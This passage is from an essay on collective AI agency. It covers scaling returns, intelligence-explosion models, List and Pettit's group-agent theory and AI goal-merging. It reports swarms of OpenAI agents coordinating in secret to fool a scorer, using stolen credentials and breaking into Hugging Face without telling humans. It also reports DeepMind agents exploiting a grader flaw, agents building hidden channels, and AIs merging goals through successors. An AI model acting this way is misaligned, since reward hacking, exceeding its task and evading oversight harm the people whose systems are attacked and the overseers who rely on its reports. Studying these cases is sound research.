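In October 2026 Naam generalized Brown's point. He thinks additional agents mostly add speed, letting a company solve many problems at once or one problem sooner, but do much less to help it solve harder problems.

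Naam compares different kinds of diminishing returns by supposing that output grows as input raised to some power a. Doubling the output then takes 2^(1/a) times as much input. The table gives his figures and the output that 10,000 agents would produce compared with one.

| Power (a) | Input needed to double output | Output of 10,000 agents, relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10,000 |
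| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 2.5 |

Returns can be worse than any of these. If they are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount, say five points on a test. Returns can also level off completely. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic or worse returns in success on harder problems, though he would like more data.

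Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support him. According to Understanding AI, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and further increases added much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, whose researchers each used 124 times as many tokens as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments grew as a power of the number of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, at the bottom of the table. The comparison is crude because experiments also need processors, and the extra tokens may have gone into designing better experiments or into other work.

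Some evidence contradicts him. In September, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, compared teams of agents with single agents that had plenty of time and resources. According to Understanding AI, the teams still scored higher on certain benchmarks, and only a team ever finished one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where the agents could check their progress along the way, perhaps because one agent can keep track of only so much at once. If this holds beyond a few examples, a group can solve some problems that none of its members could solve alone, even with unlimited time.

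Speed and ability are also harder to distinguish at large scales. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the speed of a team of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, much as economists find for human teams. If the Navier–Stokes run scaled the same way, its 88 hours would correspond to one to six years of work by a single agent. OpenAI could in principle have waited that long, but speed is part of the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, so a collective could partly meet it by being fast.

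### When the work is AI research

Speed matters most in AI research, where faster progress could speed up further progress and set off Good's intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) try to estimate whether this loop would accelerate. They calculate that OpenAI can already generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens for a day's research, that is enough to run 20 million AI researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

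What 20 million researchers would achieve depends on an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and E is the amount of research labour. λ describes how much extra labour helps, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of published estimates for three areas of AI research. With A held fixed, doubling E makes software improve 2^1.40, or about 2.6, times as fast. Naam quotes this figure and rightly calls it an assumption, since it follows directly from the value used for λ.

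A value of λ above 1 means that each additional researcher makes the others more productive, which seems optimistic for very large groups. If a laboratory went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, λ = 1.40 implies that progress would be about 400,000 times as fast, whereas λ = 0.6, the middle of Ord's range, implies about 250 times. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models may fail for very large amounts of labour, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some problems must be solved in sequence. The historical estimates also measure labour by the number of people who published papers. Computing power was growing rapidly in the same years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware.

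Lowering λ to Ord's 0.6 means lowering β too, because both are estimated from the same history. When software and the research workforce both grow at steady rates, the data mostly determine the ratio of λ to β, which here is about 1.39. If extra researchers helped less than Chan and colleagues assume, ideas must also have been getting harder to find more slowly than they assume, or the progress we saw would not have happened. This matters because when research is fully automated, E grows in proportion to A, and progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β left at 1.01, progress would fade. With the ratio held at 1.39, β is about 0.43 and progress still accelerates, but more slowly. By their method, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about three years, compared with their own figure of a year and a half.

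If returns are logarithmic instead, the difficulty of finding new ideas eventually outgrows the benefit of more researchers for any β above zero, and the loop dies down by itself. So Naam disagrees with Chan and colleagues less about the exact value of λ than about whether any power law still holds with millions of researchers. Nobody has run an experiment of that size, and Naam's evidence comes mostly from teams of agents attempting fixed problems, where adding agents may not have the same effect as in research.

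Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests treating the ability to use many researchers at once as a technology in its own right. The usual models focus on how quickly society can supply more research effort, but we also need to know how quickly it is learning to use that effort in parallel. Human laboratories invented some methods for doing this, including shared databases and version control, and AI teams might invent better ones. Epoch AI still expects automated research to lead to a technological explosion, but thinks we can't predict when from the usual evidence.

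Brown doesn't expect agents to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup.

### Agents that OpenAI trained to cooperate

The strongest results so far come from groups of agents that were prepared to work together. In June 2025 Brown compared AIs to cavemen because each worked alone, without anything like a civilisation to connect them. Attempts to make agents cooperate had mostly relied on fixed roles and formal hierarchies. OpenAI has since trained some of its models in environments with other agents, given them tools for sending messages, and encouraged them to achieve objectives together. Brown called this very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

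The agents now organise themselves. Those that broke into Hugging Face in July organised themselves without instructions to form teams, but OpenAI had trained the disposition to do so. These swarms are therefore not evidence that capable agents will pool their abilities whenever they meet. Cooperation does not develop automatically with intelligence, or OpenAI would not have found it so hard to train.

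However, a skill that one company has trained can spread to groups of agents that nobody planned. A company can sell a cooperative model to millions of customers, whose agents would all be able to divide up work and report back. It is unclear how well those habits would transfer, because OpenAI's agents learned to work with close copies of themselves on a common objective, while agents on the open internet have different owners who may want different things.

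### Groups without a plan

The best experimental evidence on unplanned cooperation is SwarmWorld, a simulation by Pal, Wang and Buehler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes how initially identical agents share an environment and build things that persist in it. In the main experiments, 200 agents started at one point on a grid of 72 by 54 squares, which had resources such as minerals, fungi and seaweed but also droughts, pollution and storms. The researchers didn't assign any agent the role of engineer or manager.

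The researchers compared four conditions. In the first, agents could talk, write notes, teach, trade, and edit the programs that ran each other's devices. In the second, they could not talk but could still copy existing tools and programs. The third also removed these cultural traces, so agents saw only physical changes in the world around them. In the fourth, 100 agents each worked alone in a separate world, and the researchers took the best results. Agents that shared a world came to specialise, with some exploring and others building or maintaining devices, and they switched roles as circumstances changed.

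In one test, the researchers removed all the agents and left their constructions exposed to the weather. Constructions from the shared world where agents neither talked nor copied each other scored an average of 0.0446 for keeping services running, about 25% higher than the 0.0356 for the best solitary agent's constructions. The shared world had more agents, which may account for part of the gap. According to Envisioning, shared societies built a broader and more resilient range of technology, but solitary search remained competitive at producing the single strongest device.

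Unplanned groups therefore seem better at covering a wide range of needs than at reaching a new level of ability. This suggests they could supply the breadth that a collective superintelligence would need, but it somewhat weakens the case that a crowd of ordinary agents will outthink the best one. Ants coordinate in a similar way, by reacting to the traces other ants leave, and their colonies accomplish a great deal without abstract reasoning.

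Even very small groups can develop some order. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents could send each other messages and share a store of text that gradually decayed. The agents remembered nothing between turns except what they wrote down. They began to cooperate without being told to, worked out ways to manage the store, and kept rewriting and extending their stories before the text was lost. Jones and Hauert compare this to termites building a mound. The experiment shows that agents can keep a common project going, but it didn't measure whether three agents could solve anything that one could not.

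In both experiments, the researchers still chose the models and built the world. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was less planned. Its agents belonged to many different people and ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to everything on its user's computer. In *Into the mist* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described what he found there on 1 February. Topics included whether agents should relate to Claude as a god and how it feels to have one's underlying model switched from Claude to Kimi. There were also cryptocurrency scams, warnings about security holes in OpenClaw, and posts about what the most popular posts had in common.

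Moltbook is the closest of these cases to a collective without a designer, and despite its large population it is the least impressive as a problem-solver. The warnings about security holes could have been useful to other agents, but the members had no common task, and nothing on the site rewarded them for a joint result. An owner can also tell an agent what to post, so even the stranger conversations are weak evidence of what the agents would do if left alone.

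## When a group of agents counts as an agent itself

Moltbook's members had no common task, and nobody would describe the site as a whole as wanting anything. But people do talk about companies this way. They say that Toyota wants to sell more cars in India, or thinks demand will rise, and they use these descriptions to predict what Toyota will do. An undesigned superintelligence would be most worrying if it were more like Toyota than like Moltbook, because an agent would look for ways around people who tried to stop it.

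### List and Pettit's conditions

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), give the best-known account of when a group is an agent. For them an agent is any system that meets three conditions:

1. It has representations, which are states that depict how things are.
2. It has motivations, which are states that specify how things should be.
3. It can process both, and it acts to change the world when the world doesn't match its motivations.

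Their simplest example of an agent is a small robot on a table that looks for cylinders lying on their sides and sets them upright. You can predict what it will do without knowing anything about its wiring. They don't require an agent to be conscious.

An agent doesn't have to be perfectly rational, but its representations can't contradict each other too often. If the robot represents the same cylinder as both upright and fallen, it has as much reason to leave the cylinder alone as to pick it up. Groups have trouble avoiding such contradictions.

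### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three partners own a restaurant and might open a second one. P is the claim that the site they have found is good, and Q is the claim that they can afford the loan. They will go ahead only if both are true.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partner | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Second partner | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Third partner | rejects | accepts | rejects |
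| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each partner's views are consistent, yet a majority accepts P, a majority accepts Q, and a majority rejects "P and Q". Lawyers first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and Pettit named the general version the discursive dilemma. If a bank asks the partners whether they are ready to expand, the majority's answer depends on whether the bank asks about P and Q together or separately.

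A cleverer voting rule doesn't help. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet all of these requirements when the claims depend on each other as they do here:

- The rule works whatever the members think, provided each member is consistent.
- The group's views are consistent and complete, so that for every claim it accepts either the claim or its negation.
- All members count equally.
- The group's view on each claim depends only on what members think about that claim, and the rule is the same for every claim.

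With three members, P, Q and "not both" each have two supporters, and those for "not both" are the second and third partners. If members count equally and the rule is the same for every claim, the group has to treat these three claims alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it has to accept "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q", which is also contradictory. The same problem can arise in larger groups. In a group of five, it arises if two members accept both claims, one accepts only P, one accepts only Q and one accepts neither, since each of the three claims then has three supporters. In a group with an even number of members, it arises if they tie on P, because P and "not P" then have equal support.

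So a group that wants to stay coherent has to give something up. It can give up equal weight and let one partner decide everything. It can leave questions open, for instance by requiring unanimity, although the restaurant partners would then have no view on any of the three claims. It can do without a rule that copes with every combination of opinions, which works if the members talk until they mostly agree or were similar to begin with. List and Pettit prefer to drop the last requirement. The partners could vote only on P and Q and accept whatever follows, in which case they open the second restaurant although two of the three think they shouldn't. (The theorem is about judgements. For goals there is a related theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which the group's goal is a weighted sum of its members' goals.)

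A coherent group may therefore hold a view that most of its members reject. This is the main reason List and Pettit think group agents are real and not just a way of talking about their members.

For a group with no designed decision procedure, the theorem means that combining the views of reasonable members is not enough to make the group coherent. But none of the ways around this requires a designer. One member may start giving orders, a custom may develop about who decides what, or the members may be so alike that they rarely disagree. Whether an undesigned group is an agent therefore depends on whether something like this is true of it. Anderson observes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups, and the example of the restaurant partners shows that even consistency may not carry over.

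### Ants, markets, companies and copies

An ant colony does surprisingly well on List and Pettit's conditions. When a colony of small rock ants needs a new home, scouts inspect the candidates and lead nestmates to the ones they like, starting sooner if the site is better. Once enough ants have gathered at one site, they start carrying the rest of the colony there. The number of ants at each site thus represents how good it is, and the colony acts on the result. In 2011 the biologists Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt reported that an irrelevant third option could change which of two nests a single ant preferred but didn't sway whole colonies, so the colonies were more coherent than their members. A colony's agency covers only a narrow range of choices, and it arose because worker ants mostly don't reproduce, so natural selection favours colonies that choose well as a whole.

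A market has something like representations, because prices reflect how scarce things are, but it is harder to show that it has motivations of its own. A shortage pushes up the price and brings in more supply, which can look like the market correcting itself. A government price cap often leads to a black market, which can look like the market finding a way round an obstacle. We can predict both from the traders' aims, and adding that the market itself wants supply to match demand doesn't improve the prediction. If traders stopped wanting to make money, nothing else in the market would keep it going.

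A company usually meets all three conditions by design. It has accounts and forecasts, a budget that sets out its goals, and managers with the authority to resolve contradictions, such as when a sales team promises a feature that the engineers have cancelled. It can also keep pursuing a plan after everyone who drew it up has left.

Copies of one model are harder to classify. They start with the same knowledge and habits, so they should agree more often than people do, which is one way around the theorem. But if each copy works for a different customer, what one learns doesn't reach the others. Copies can also conflict even when they share a goal. If two copies each aim to help their own user, and one user is buying a house from the other, one copy will negotiate for a lower price and the other for a higher one. A million copies working separately are a million agents, or perhaps a million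 episodes in the life of one type of agent, but not a group agent. To become one, they would need at least a shared store of information and an aim that refers to the same thing for all of them.

### Large models as social technologies

Some researchers think that even a single large model is the wrong sort of thing to be an agent. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare such models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a good, and a bureaucracy condenses complicated lives into forms and categories, though both lose a great deal of information. In their view, a language model does the same with human text. Farrell and colleagues would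 rather ask what social scientists ask about markets and bureaucracies, such as who gains from them and what they leave out, than ask when AI will become smarter than people.

This is a good description of the cumulative route. A model's weights condense the work of millions of writers, and a file of weights does nothing until someone runs it. It fits less well once a developer gives the model tools and a task that takes days. The system then has a goal, keeps track of how things stand and changes its plan when something fails, so it meets List and Pettit's conditions however it came by its knowledge. The word "bureaucracy" also causes trouble for the contrast between social technologies and agents. A tax office is a social technology if anything is, but it also has files on everybody, a target for revenue and the means to pursue people who don't pay. Showing that something is a social technology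 therefore leaves open whether it is an agent as well. (James Evans went on to write the 2026 paper on intelligence as a social product, in which societies of AI agents have a much larger part.)

### Agency in layers and in parts

Other writers doubt that there has to be a single answer to where the agent is. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher in Prague, argued in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) that we lack a good formal theory of agents made of other agents. Game theory describes how agents interact side by side, but it is much less useful for describing a company and its departments, or a department and its staff, where you might want to ascribe beliefs and goals to both levels and ask how each changes the other. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, wants what he calls a scale-free theory, whose principles apply equally to a part of a mind, a whole mind and a group of minds. His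 2025 essay treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents. The coalition needs a way of making decisions that gives its members reason to be honest about what they want.

If this is right, a person who wants both to lose weight and to eat cake differs only in degree from a firm with departments that disagree. It also means that a group can be an agent while its members remain agents, so finding that each AI in a network has its own goal isn't enough to show whether the network has one.

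To act effectively, an agent needs a goal, an understanding of its situation, an ability to plan and some means of acting, but these can come from different systems. When a doctor treats an unconscious patient according to the patient's known wishes, the patient supplies the goal and the doctor supplies the rest. A patchwork of AI services might likewise have plenty of knowledge, planning ability and means of acting, and lack only a common goal. Whoever supplied that goal would turn the patchwork into an agent, much as a government at war can turn a market economy towards making tanks.

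These accounts so far lack a test for which level to watch if nearly everything is an agent at some level. A practical answer is to watch the level whose goals best predict what happens next. List and Pettit's conditions remain useful for identifying that level, and in 2026 researchers had a chance to apply them to two groups of AI agents.

### The Hugging Face swarm

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared system, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face's computers and gave them access to private data.

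*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened among the agents. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

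ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the way the task demands. Most of the agents that looked for help had unknowingly been given one of these targets. They soon found another way to produce the right answers, but they had read the paper describing the tests and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got their answers. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to fool a check that OpenAI never ran. The agents passed the belief that the check existed on to newcomers, and it guided what they did together, so it was the kind of representation that List and Pettit's first condition requires.

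#### How they divided the work

The agent that opened the main message board asked for help because its task seemed impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After about ten hours, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger compute budget, and the first agent sent it a file of notes and handed over its projects.

This successor became the main organiser. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents who received them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. The successor also appointed recruiters to find volunteers for risky experiments. During the attack on Hugging Face, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned members to different "lanes" of the work. Anthropic notes that AI agents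 work together well when one can use another like a tool, but struggle when they work with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy. The July swarm partly overcame this problem by creating a hierarchy.

The group also developed rules. Agents named an "owner" for a shared file or project, and could post HOLD or VETO to stop others from acting. In one case, a file a team needed disappeared and its owner didn't answer. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later came back, thanked it and agreed to leave the file alone. Another agent asked on the board whether it could email a researcher for data. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first obeyed, although the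 group raised no similar objection to stolen credentials.

These arrangements closely match the ways around List and Pettit's theorem. Coordinators had more influence than other members, owners decided particular questions, and nearly all members ran on the same model and so started out alike. OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in some settings, but nobody designed these rules or told the agents to adopt them.

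The rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. Others ignored holds, and one agent found that somebody had overwritten a file it had told everyone to leave alone. Because anyone could post under any name, an agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody had intended. The agents responded by adopting digital signatures, and by the end of 13 July at least 19 of them had posted keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

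#### How they described themselves

In their reasoning, the agents called each other "peers" and the whole group a "collective" or a team. One wrote, "We should obey collective." Another found credentials for a cloud service, checked whether the board had forbidden their use, and, seeing that it hadn't, took this as permission to look around. When agents noticed something alarming, they sometimes reported it to the board. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none did.

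Agents' talk of being a team is weak evidence that they form a group agent, because models learn from human text and humans talk about teams all the time. What the agents gave up for the group is better evidence. Several did experiments that could end their own runs, and some did crash or lose their targets. One agent had promised to take part but tried to put it off for two hours, and another pressed it to take part, arguing that the result would save hundreds. The reluctant agent wrote that its instinct was not to throw away its remaining budget, but that taking part was fairer to the others, and it decided to go ahead.

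However, the agents still had individual goals, which could override the group's. Most of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or believed the scorer would fail them anyway for having already seen the answer. The agent that invented one of these experiments, a way to send back information about the scorer after submitting, dropped it from its own submission because it judged that the risk to its own score outweighed the benefit to the group.

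#### One agent or many with the same idea

The most striking sign of unity came on 11 July. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it, many leaving other projects to do so. The agents knew the attack was outside their tasks. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out, and a few limited what they did, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

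A crowd that runs from a burning theatre is also nearly unanimous, but it isn't an agent. Each person has the same reason to run. To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the others. The labels overlap and nobody checked them closely. If they are roughly right, most of the agents had a reason to join that didn't depend on loyalty to the group, although they learned of the opportunity from the group.

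The members were also far from a random sample. At most about 6% of the agents OpenAI had launched ended up on the board, and they were mostly the ones that had looked for a way to cheat. An agent that only did its task would never have seen a message, so its views couldn't count against the unity of the group.

The group survived the loss of individual members fairly well, since notes and conventions passed from one agent to the next. It did much worse when it lost many at once. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine. The stopped agents included all eleven that an AI classifier had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack by then. Activity fell sharply, although by the next day a new coordinator had emerged and some of the remaining agents had returned to an earlier project.

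The swarm met the first two of List and Pettit's conditions. It had shared representations and a shared motivation to find a general way past the scorer, though most members held that motivation for the sake of their own results. It met the third condition only in part, because it could allocate work, change direction and act on a large scale but had no dependable way to settle conflicts between members. I would call it a loose and short-lived group agent, and my hesitation is mostly about how well we know the facts. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that it may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The agents also did not reach their main goal in the period studied, and Wijk and colleagues are unsure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

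### DeepMind's 100 agents

Two months later a team at Google DeepMind led by Davide Paglieri published an experiment in which the members of a group turned against each other. The team told 100 agents to work together to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents had a public message board, private messages, and a library that automatically stored every proof the grading program accepted. The instructions forbade cheating.

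After 57 minutes the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then one of them discovered a flaw in the grader, and within another 27 minutes the remaining 34 counted as solved, though their proofs were worthless. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that nine of the 100 agents exploited the flaw without much hesitation, five refused at first but later exploited it too, and 24 objected. The other 62 never noticed, and many were still working on hard proofs when the problems ran out.

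According to tbreak, these agents had the same weights and core instructions, and differed only in randomly assigned mathematical personas. Yet they disagreed about something as basic as whether a proof has to be genuine, and the split also appeared in repeated runs. A common origin is therefore not enough to make a set of copies act as a single agent.

Their circumstances seem to have divided them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that each problem closed permanently once one agent submitted an accepted proof, so every fake proof left the honest agents with fewer problems to solve. One agent that converted to cheating reasoned that the threat of punishment must be a bluff, since others were cheating without consequences. Another wrote that it had to cheat faster. On the July message board, by contrast, a trick that worked for one agent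 would work for everyone, so members gained by sharing it.

One objector examined the library, told its colleagues that they had been swindled, demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats, and went on strike. Another tested the trick privately, declined to use it, wrote on the public board that the whole exercise was a sham, and left. Several objectors and a few of the cheats suggested repairs to the grader. But Clark reports that the agents could not remove a fake proof, dispute a claim or punish anyone. Their complaints went to an address that nobody read until the run was over.

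Disagreement alone doesn't disqualify a group from being an agent. A company with whistleblowers is still a company, and it may be a better one for having them. But in this experiment, objections couldn't change the group's official view. Whoever first got a proof past the grader settled that problem for everybody, permanently. In terms of the theorem, this gives up equal weight completely, since each problem has its own dictator. The resulting record had no open questions, but it listed 71 problems as solved when 34 of them weren't. Although 38 of the 100 members knew about the trick, no amount of evidence could change the record.

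The group therefore weakly met the first condition, because its members relied on the library as a common record. It didn't meet the second, because its members were divided between proving theorems and collecting credit for them. It didn't meet the third either, because individual agents could check the record and act on what they found, but the group as a whole could not. Paglieri and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis, and tbreak quotes them as calling it "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity."

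The two groups differed in too many ways to show that agents unite when they share an interest and split when they compete. They ran on different companies' models, and OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate. Everyone in DeepMind's experiment was a member from the start, whereas the July swarm recruited its members from agents that were already breaking the rules. DeepMind's group would have looked very united if its cheats had been the only agents able to find the message board.

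Paglieri and colleagues think swarms need better institutions. They recommend penalties that grow with repeated offences and, as The Indian Express reports, rules that the agents choose collectively. They also want agents to have open channels that humans can monitor, since agents without them tend to build hidden ones. These measures would probably have helped the objectors. They would also have given the group a way to reach a common decision and make its members keep to it, which it most clearly lacked by List and Pettit's standard, so institutions that make a swarm easier to govern may also make it more of an agent.

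## Whether separate agents could merge their goals

Better institutions might have held DeepMind's 100 agents to common decisions, but each agent would still have had its own aims. Some writers expect advanced AIs to merge their goals. Two AIs with different aims could build a successor that pursues a compromise between those aims, give it everything they have, and shut themselves down. They would not need to merge their minds to do this.

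### Trade or merge

The idea goes back at least to July 2008, when Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, posted *trade or merge?* to a mailing list (Dai, 2008). Dai started with companies, which can cooperate by trading or merging. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, since the people who run a large company don't always do what its owners want.

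Dai thought AIs could get a better bargain by creating a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it. He concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left. Minds that couldn't merge could rewrite themselves to share a goal while a trusted third party checked the result, although he noticed that the last two groups would have no third party.

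The blogger Scott Alexander later told a more colourful version, quoted at length in the *value handshakes* entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in Andromeda build one whose goal is thumbtacks. A war would waste resources, and the loser might do terrible damage before it was defeated. If both AIs can predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning, they can avoid the war by replacing themselves with an agreed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

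A superintelligence that arose this way would have been designed by AIs that no longer existed, and it would have a goal that no human maker had chosen.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Dai had a good reason to propose a weighted average. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that under fairly mild conditions a joint agent's utility function must have this form. Each member has to rank gambles consistently, which here means that it maximises expected utility, and so does the joint agent. Whenever all the members are indifferent between two options, the joint agent has to be indifferent too. Then

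U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + c

where U is the joint agent's utility, each u is a member's utility, each w is that member's weight, and c is a constant that affects no decision. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, add the condition that rules out negative weights, which is that the joint agent must rank one option at least as high as another whenever every member does. Mongin (1994) counts the theorem among the most fascinating results of early social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions.

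If two options are worth the same to every member, they must be worth the same to the joint agent, so its utility can depend only on theirs. A fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes is worth the average of the two, both to each member and to the joint agent. In general, this is possible only if the joint agent's utility is a linear function of the members' utilities.

But the theorem doesn't give Alexander's 60–40 mix. Suppose each AI's utility is simply the number of paperclips or thumbtacks, and a gram of steel makes one of either. A successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gains 0.6 from each paperclip and 0.4 from each thumbtack, so it makes only paperclips. To get the mix, each AI must value additional items less as their number grows. If their utilities are logarithmic, for example, the successor chooses the paperclip share x that maximises 0.6·ln x + 0.4·ln(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6.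 Otherwise, the AIs could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war.

Weights are also meaningless until the members agree on units of utility. Multiplying one AI's utility function by ten doesn't change the AI's preferences, but it gives that AI ten times as much influence over the successor if the weights stay the same.

### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, consider this assumption quite restrictive, since everyone wants peace and prosperity but people disagree widely about how to get them. Danan and colleagues cite many earlier studies showing that when members have different beliefs, no joint agent of Harsanyi's kind can respect all their unanimous preferences, except in special cases such as a dictatorship.

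Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what members with different beliefs should build instead. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20, and none 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the bet, but a robot with fixed weights can't carry it out, because the colour doesn't affect the value it assigns to each way of dividing the cake.

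An efficient joint agent therefore has to change its weights as it learns. It multiplies each member's weight by the probability which that member had given to what the agent then observed. For two members,

new w₁ = w₁·P₁(o) / (w₁·P₁(o) + w₂·P₂(o))

where o is the observation and P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities the members gave it. The agent also uses each member's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that member.

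Suppose two members start with equal weights of 0.5, and the first gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the second gives it 0.4. If the event happens, multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the new weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If it doesn't happen, multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the new weights are 1/4 and 3/4.

Both members like this arrangement in advance because each expects to be right. Given its own beliefs, the first member expects an average weight of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or about 58%. The second expects 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 3/4, which is also about 58%. Critch (2017) makes the point more generally in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. If both members would like to make a bet that the joint agent could settle, they can still improve the agent's design by their own standards.

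In a note in his original post, Dai proposed a different method for this case, in which the successor would average the members' beliefs as well as their utilities. With equal weights, it would split the cake, because an even split is worth 40 to Alice and Bob together and a whole cake only 30. Gilboa and colleagues arrive at much the same method by requiring the joint agent to respect unanimous preferences only when members agree on the probabilities involved.

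They defend this restriction with the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Winning is worth 1 to each, losing is worth −5 and calling it off is worth 0. Both want to fight only because each is at least 85% sure he will win, and they can't both be right. Mongin (2016) calls such agreement "spurious unanimity" and denies that it gives society any reason to approve. This is a good objection to a government that settles policy by such bets, but merging AIs are in the position of the duellists and don't need anyone else's approval. The objection would have force if the AIs compared their evidence first, because sharing it would probably remove many of their disagreements, and with them the bets. Critch's theorem covers only the disagreements that remain after each side knows what the other believes.

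Those that remain could still make the merger very unequal. If ten events like the one above happened in a row, the second member's weight would fall below 0.1 per cent. It would then have a strong reason to withdraw if it still could, and Critch and Russell warn that such a contract works only if the parties remain willing to honour it after its bets are settled. Replacing the members would solve this problem, because none would be left to withdraw.

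### Setting the starting weights

Neither Harsanyi nor Critch determines what the initial weights should be. Critch points out that a successor that serves the first member and ignores the second is also efficient, in the sense that nobody can make one member better off without making the other worse off. No sensible second member would agree to this, because each member compares the offer with what it could get without a deal. For rival superintelligences, having no deal might mean war.

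Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who observed that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiation to fighting. Suppose A and B are competing for resources worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Then A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. A common way to pick one, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is to maximise the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Here, that gives A 60 and B 40.

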